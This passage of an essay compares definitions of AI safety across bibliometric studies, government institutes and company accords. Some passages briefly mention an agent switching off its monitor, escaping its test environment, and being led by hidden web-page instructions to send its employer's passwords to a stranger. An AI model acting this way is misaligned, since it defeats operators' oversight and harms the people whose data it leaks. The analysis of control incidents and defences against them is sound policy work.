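This reply to the argument from ancestry is sound, but Silva and Oduro also have evidence about current research. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race in their abstracts, and none named Black communities. These figures partly reflect Silva and Oduro's definition, which assigns most research on social bias to ethics. Silva and Oduro therefore also recorded the words that papers used, however the papers were classified. Of 254 papers that focused on race, only 3 described racial harm in the language of safety.

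Safety and ethics researchers also accept different kinds of evidence. About 94 per cent of the safety papers Silva and Oduro examined used automated measurements, compared with 69 per cent of the ethics papers. About 1 per cent of the safety papers studied people, compared with 10.5 per cent of the ethics papers. If safety researchers set the standards of a merged field, interviews with people harmed by AI might become harder to publish. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition would include such studies, but it doesn't specify which standards of evidence the merged field would use.

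Some of Silva and Oduro's evidence still supports closer contact between safety and ethics research. Several ethics papers found that filters for toxic language, and training meant to make models behave well, disadvantaged speakers of African American English. A safety team that never read ethics research might install such a filter and count it as a success. Silva and Oduro want AI evaluation to be accountable to Black communities, and they do not argue that ethics should stay separate.

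Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend that researchers who study social harms and those who study catastrophic harms publish in the same places and attend the same conferences. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that this would be enough. It sorts papers by how they treat the other field, using a scheme that *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) credits to Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh. Some 95.4 per cent of the papers did not engage with the other field. Of the remaining 163, 72 fell under "compartmentalized coexistence", in which groups share venues but talk past each other. Another 59 engaged critically and constructively, and 32 were hostile.

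The 95.4 per cent figure is less troubling than it sounds, because a researcher who cleans up noisy data may have no reason to discuss either racism or extinction. *Studying People to Study AI* also says that safety research has expanded in response to its critics, to include governance and system safety. But researchers still coexisted without real exchange more often than they offered constructive criticism, so a joint conference would achieve little unless attendees discussed their disagreements.

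## What the choice of definition changes

How people define AI safety affects how much research on it there appears to be, and what governments and companies do in its name.

### What counts as a safety paper

Analysts at Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory, which publishes an online almanac of AI research, found no authoritative definition of AI safety research, so they wrote their own. It covers research that focuses on making AI systems do their intended jobs in real-world conditions with "minimal adverse side effects".

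This is close to the engineering meaning, except that it describes research. Topics that usually count include robustness, explainability, alignment, bias, monitoring, and training for users and developers. Most research on protecting private data does not count, and neither does research that uses AI to make something else safer, such as software for preventing crime. Policy research is less likely to count because it usually tries to give other people reasons to build safer systems, rather than directly addressing how to build them.

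The analysts also leave out research agendas. By their rules, the 2015 priorities would probably not count as AI safety research, although one of the phrase's two meanings comes from them. Forecasts of unemployment would probably not count either, because the analysts consider only the direct effects of a system in use.

They make a similar distinction in ethics. An article arguing that AI developers should prefer utilitarianism to an ethics of duty probably doesn't count, while an article on how to make a system follow utilitarian values probably does. This is practical for a database, but it leaves out the work of choosing a good moral theory for the machine to follow.

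There were too many articles to read, so the analysts trained a program to imitate their judgement. They first labelled a sample by hand, then wrote simple rules, many based on keywords, for guessing whether an article is about safety. They kept a rule only if at least 74% of the articles it picked out were about safety. They used these rules to label a larger set roughly, trained a classifier on those labels, and ran it on all the English-language AI articles in their collection.

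A rule that is wrong a quarter of the time can still be useful when combined with others that make different mistakes. But one of the clues the analysts considered was the year of publication. If a classifier learns that recent articles are more likely to be about safety, that assumption will account for part of any growth it finds. ETO tells readers to treat its safety figures as estimates and warns that its deliberately broad definition may not suit someone concerned only with longer-term dangers.

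### One collection, several totals

The effect of a definition is easiest to see by applying different definitions to the same papers. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller collected 102,329 papers published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They wrote lists of 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and 11,831 papers matched at least one keyword. They then used a language model to screen the titles and abstracts and remove papers whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics, which left 6,442.

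Roytburg and Miller scored each remaining paper by dividing its safety keyword matches by its total keyword matches. A paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75. They called a paper "pure" safety if it scored 1, "pure" ethics if it scored 0, and "mixed" if it fell in between. They classified the papers' writers in the same way.

| What counts as AI safety | Papers | Share of all papers | Authors |
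|---|---|---|---|
| Pure safety only | 2,874 | 2.8% | 9,634 |
| Pure safety and mixed | 3,483 | 3.4% | 13,426 |
| Safety, mixed and ethics | 6,442 | 6.3% | 20,690 |

Using the broadest definition, with nothing else changed, more than doubles the number of papers. ETO's definition would probably give a total between those in the last two rows, since it includes research on bias but excludes most research on privacy and the theory of fairness.

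Counts of people vary even more. Of the authors with at least two papers in the collection, only 1,233 wrote purely about safety. The larger total, 20,690, is almost 17 times as high, so someone could cite the first figure to argue that hardly anyone works on AI safety, or the second to argue that many people do. Neither is a count of full-time safety researchers. In the larger total, a student who helped with one paper counts as much as someone who has worked only on safety for years.

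Different definitions can also produce similar percentages by coincidence. Silva and Oduro's 2,182 safety papers made up 3.1 per cent of their own collection, which is close to the first two rows of the table. But they put general robustness research in a separate class, whereas Roytburg and Miller's safety keywords include "distributional shift" and "AI robustness", so the two teams may have counted rather different papers.

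### What the keywords decide

Some keywords are on the opposite list from the one a reader might expect. "AI control" and "shutdown problem" are safety terms, but "human-in-the-loop" and "meaningful human control" are ethics terms. A paper on keeping a person in charge of a military drone, Yampolskiy's own example of safety engineering, could therefore count as pure ethics. "Job automation" and "economic displacement" are also ethics terms, so the lists split the 2015 agenda between the two fields. "Testing" and "validation" are safety terms, so a paper that tests hiring software for gender bias could count as mixed.

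Roytburg and Miller checked their keyword lists against 225 papers they had labelled by hand. The keywords found 91 per cent of the safety papers and 80 per cent of the ethics papers, but they also picked out unrelated papers, with false-positive rates of 41 per cent for safety and 56 per cent for ethics. Roytburg and Miller therefore added the language model, whose decisions closely matched those of two human readers in a sample of 120.

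The language model could remove irrelevant papers but could not restore papers the keywords missed. The ethics list missed one in five, about twice the rate of the safety list, so the count may understate ethics research more than safety research. Both lists may miss more papers than these rates suggest, because the hand-labelled safety and ethics papers came from the same surveys that supplied the keywords. The final labels also depend on the keywords, so a stray safety term is enough to change a paper's label from pure ethics to mixed.

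### How separate are safety and ethics?

Roytburg and Miller built a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and linked those who had written together. They report that 83.1 per cent of the links join authors on the same side, safety or ethics. If pure safety and pure ethics authors had picked co-authors at random from both groups, the figure would have been about 50 per cent.

The difference is large, but co-authors usually share a subject. Heart surgeons, for example, write mostly with other heart surgeons. Roytburg and Miller don't compare safety and ethics with another pair of neighbouring fields, so it is hard to tell whether the division is unusual.

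The calculation also seems not to treat mixed authors as a separate group, although they made up 51 per cent of the authors in the network. Roytburg and Miller report that 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' links stay within safety, and 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers' links stay within ethics. For every 100 links between the two groups, that implies about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, so 491 of 591 links, or 83.1 per cent, are same-side. The figures fit exactly if every link joins two people who are each classed as either safety or ethics researchers. This suggests that the calculation either assigned each mixed author to a side or left them out, which would omit the people most likely to connect the two fields.

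Roytburg and Miller's other results are weaker. Starting from a safety researcher and moving from co-author to co-author, one can reach 16.9 per cent of ethics researchers within five steps, compared with an expected 21.5 per cent if the labels were randomly shuffled. But starting from an ethics researcher, one can reach only 15.0 per cent of other ethics researchers, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another.

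Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact between the fields depends on a small elite, because 58.0 per cent of the shortest routes between them pass through the best-connected 1 per cent of authors. With the safety and ethics labels shuffled, the figure was still 52.9 per cent. Most of this dependence therefore arises because a few people have many co-authors, and has little to do with the division between safety and ethics. The study is good evidence that the two groups mostly write separately, but not that their connections are especially fragile.

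### What governments mean by safety

Officials also struggle to define AI safety, but their choice of definition affects budgets and inspections. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* introduction, written for the international meeting of November 2023, says that AI safety has no universally agreed definition. It suggests "the prevention and mitigation of harms from AI", including deliberate harms.

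This definition resembles the one Harding and Kirk-Giannini later defended for research, but it covers any way of preventing harm, so a police raid on a gang that uses AI for fraud would count. It is broader than the engineering meaning but narrower than the agenda meaning in one respect, because it doesn't include making AI beneficial.

The AI Safety Institute that Britain founded at the same time had a more specific purpose. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* describes its mission as to "minimise surprise" from rapid and unexpected advances in AI, partly by developing what people need to understand the risks. Like safety engineers, its founders wanted to predict the behaviour of particular machines, but they also wanted to predict the progress of the technology. An institute with this mission mainly does research, and its tests become a safeguard only when a developer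 or a minister acts on the results.

The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* also takes a broad view of safety. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) quotes its aim of preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes", which makes crime a safety problem even when the AI works as intended. The report also covers labour-market disruption and the energy and water used in training. These topics are closer to the 2015 agenda than to the concerns of an engineer checking one product. But, as Dobbe complained, the report judges a single system mainly by whether its outputs are harmful.

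In September 2026 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. According to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, the order keeps the existing legal definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions. A program that sorts mail may therefore count as super intelligence in a federal document, although Bostrom used "superintelligence" for machines far more intelligent than people. Anyone who counts government documents by keyword will have to account for this difference.

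*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the US agencies for standards (NIST), electronic intelligence (NSA) and cybersecurity (CISA), uses the new vocabulary. It defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures for limiting the task or keeping people in charge.

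This definition almost exactly matches the engineering meaning. An agent that goes beyond the limits of its task causes unintended side effects, and one that escapes human oversight is no longer under control. The definition does not require anyone to be harmed, so an agent that switches off its monitor and then does its work perfectly has still caused an incident. This is sensible, because the same behavior might cause harm next time.

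The definition of a control incident leaves out actions that an attacker told the agent to take. Suppose an agent reads a web page and then sends its employer's passwords to a stranger. This is an attack if the page contained hidden instructions to send them, and a control incident if the agent did it unprompted. The people who first notice the leak can't know which it is, and they have to stop the agent either way.

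### Safety against security

Lin and colleagues want this distinction to apply generally. They define AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training or surroundings. They define AI security as a system's ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. They argue that the two need different methods, and that people who confuse them will choose the wrong ones.

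They illustrate this with a message from Alice to Bob, stock characters in cryptography. To protect the message against noise on the line, Alice can add a checksum, a number calculated from the message. In a simple version, she sends the digits 4, 1 and 7, followed by the last digit of their sum, which is 2. If noise changes the 7 to a 9, the digits add up to 14, so the checksum should be 4, and Bob knows something is wrong.

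Now suppose an eavesdropper called Eve changes the message to 9, 1 and 9. She can work out the new checksum as easily as Alice can, so she sends a 9 with it and Bob notices nothing. The checksum provides safety, but to get security against Eve, Alice has to calculate the check with a secret key that only she and Bob know.

A system can be safe but not secure, or the reverse. In Lin and colleagues' examples, a self-driving car may drive well but be easy to hack, and a medical program may keep its data private but give biased advice. Measures that improve safety or security can also weaken the other. Publishing how a model works helps outsiders find its faults, but it may also show attackers its weak points.

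Lin and colleagues' definitions of safety and security don't clearly cover a person who uses a compliant model to do harm, which is where governments most need the distinction. Suppose a criminal asks a model with no filters how to make a nerve agent and gets a correct answer. The harm isn't unintended, because the criminal wants it, and nobody has attacked the model's data, algorithms or operations. Lin and colleagues count tricking a model into ignoring its filters as a security problem, but this model had no filters to ignore.

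Their argument about methods also works less well for capable agents. An agent that breaks out of its test environment on its own is a safety problem by their definition, because no person attacked anything. But its operators need much the same access controls, logs and alarms that they would use against a human intruder. The American agencies therefore base their advice on control incidents partly on NIST's existing cybersecurity framework.

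NIST may divide the subject in another way. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a plan to update NIST's general guidance on responding to incidents. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions. Misuse would then be grouped with accidents even though it is deliberate, so intent is only one possible basis for the division. This grouping may be practical, since a company whose chatbot has helped a poisoner has no intruder to remove from its network.

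### Britain changes a word

On 14 February 2025 the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later, his department, DSIT (2025), said the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

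Most of these are crimes that people commit with AI, not attacks on AI systems. "Security" in the institute's new name therefore means something closer to national security and public protection, not what Lin and colleagues mean by it. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* accordingly announced a new criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office.

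Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* quotes Kyle as saying that the institute's work "won't change", but also reports that the institute would drop its focus on bias and free speech. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, similarly said in a statement published by the technology news site DIGIT that the focus had been on security "from the start".

One critic, in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*, objected that the government had explicitly removed bias from the institute's scope. He said people still needed to find out how AI affects jobs, inequality and the environment. Jobs were the first item on the 2015 list, so he was in effect asking the institute to keep part of the research agenda.

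Both sides could be right. If the institute's scientists had always spent most of their time on weapons and cyberattacks, their work could continue unchanged even as the government withdrew a promise to look at other harms. All these statements were made around the time of the announcement, before anyone could know what the staff would stop doing, so they are good evidence that the institute's remit narrowed but weak evidence about its daily work.

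The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* treats the UK institute's partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards the military use of advanced AI. It argues that such systems themselves threaten national security because attackers can exploit their weaknesses. An institute that helps the armed forces adopt AI and also judges whether AI is safe enough for them would have a conflict of interest. But testing a system before soldiers rely on it is also an ordinary part of safety engineering, and the partnership alone doesn't show whether the UK institute would help with adoption or only test systems.

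### America changes more than a word

The United States renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025. The reasons were more openly political than in Britain. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, complained that people had used national security to justify "censorship and regulations". Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reports that the old institute had worked on standards for transparency, robustness and reliability. The new centre was to help companies write voluntary security standards, test for dangers in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and look for hidden weaknesses in foreign systems.

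Much of this work is still AI safety in either meaning. Testing whether a model can help design a pathogen, for example, involves the same experiment whether the institution is named for safety or for innovation. The bigger change was that the centre was also supposed to protect American companies from what the administration considered excessive regulation by foreign governments, which is not part of either meaning of AI safety.

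In December 2025 the international network of AI safety institutes also dropped "safety" from its name and became a network for "measurement, evaluation and science". But Australia had announced a new AI Safety Institute a month earlier.

By the autumn of 2026 the American centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, from November 2026, describes a small office with no permanent head. One director lost the job within days of starting in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

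It had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. If AI safety means engineering safety mechanisms, an unpublished report can still work as a safeguard if the developer reads it and repairs the fault. But it adds nothing to public research, since other scientists can't check it or build on it. The public also can't tell whether the developer repaired the fault.

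Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had relayed a report of a plan to move three senior officials there. A White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department as the reason. Some observers think the move could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Others fear officials will soften its findings to please the industry.

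Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice links this to the administration's use of security language. He argues that it presents decisions about model safety as national security matters that require secrecy and executive discretion, and so neglects consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Governments have good reasons to keep some test results secret, such as a working method for breaking into power stations, but those reasons don't justify withholding a report that a model gives dangerous medical advice. A government that treats all of AI safety as a security matter may stop making this distinction.

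### What companies have to do

The signatories of the 2015 open letter asked for research, while in September 2026 the White House asked the leading AI companies for controls. Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026) describes a voluntary accord that Trump signed with Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the heads of Google, Nvidia and Anthropic, among others. The accord calls for companies to monitor the capabilities and alignment of their most advanced models during training and use, with safeguards against cyber, biological and chemical threats and unauthorised access. It also calls for them to keep internal monitoring teams and pay for independent assessments. A committee of each company's board should receive the audit reports and make sure the faults are corrected.

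These are procedural safeguards of the kind Varshney described, so the accord mostly uses the engineering meaning. It is also more complete than many promises about AI safety, because it provides for somebody to act on the auditors' findings. Its main weakness is enforcement. The accord is only "morally binding", and by November the administration had not said how it would check whether companies complied.

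Zuckerberg said the arrangement should assure people that the technology would operate as intended. That is what Russell and colleagues meant by "robust", but it doesn't cover "beneficial", the other quality named in their title. A company could pass every audit in the accord without anyone asking whether its product was good for society.

The advice from NIST, NSA and CISA is more practical still, with ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. Companies should prepare technical controls, watch for unexpected activity, and check the monitors themselves. If something goes wrong, they should keep the evidence, shut down the activity, and strengthen the containment before letting the agents work again. They should then tell the people affected, the government and the public. A company could follow all ten practices without knowing why its agent misbehaved.

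An agent's mistakes can be hard to see even when people are looking for them. Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of the reliability study by Rabanser and colleagues, told the Associated Press that testers used to check only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight. But an agent might buy two wrong flights with the customer's money before booking the right one. Testers have to examine each step to find such mistakes, and there is still no standard way to do so.

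The government's role is also unclear. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology organisation, asked what government testing is for if companies also set up their own evaluations and hire outside firms. One answer is that companies can limit what those firms see or stop using them. The American road-safety agency, by contrast, crash-tests cars, publishes the results and sets national standards. It has less reason to be lenient than a hired firm because carmakers cannot dismiss it.

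OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the government's centre more money and support. Even a company that takes safety seriously has other reasons to want this, since a strong public tester would also examine its competitors. But a tester can check only for problems that its definition of safety covers. If it defines safety as keeping an agent within its task and under human control, it will look for escapes and unauthorised actions, and someone else will have to examine who benefits when the agent does its job.
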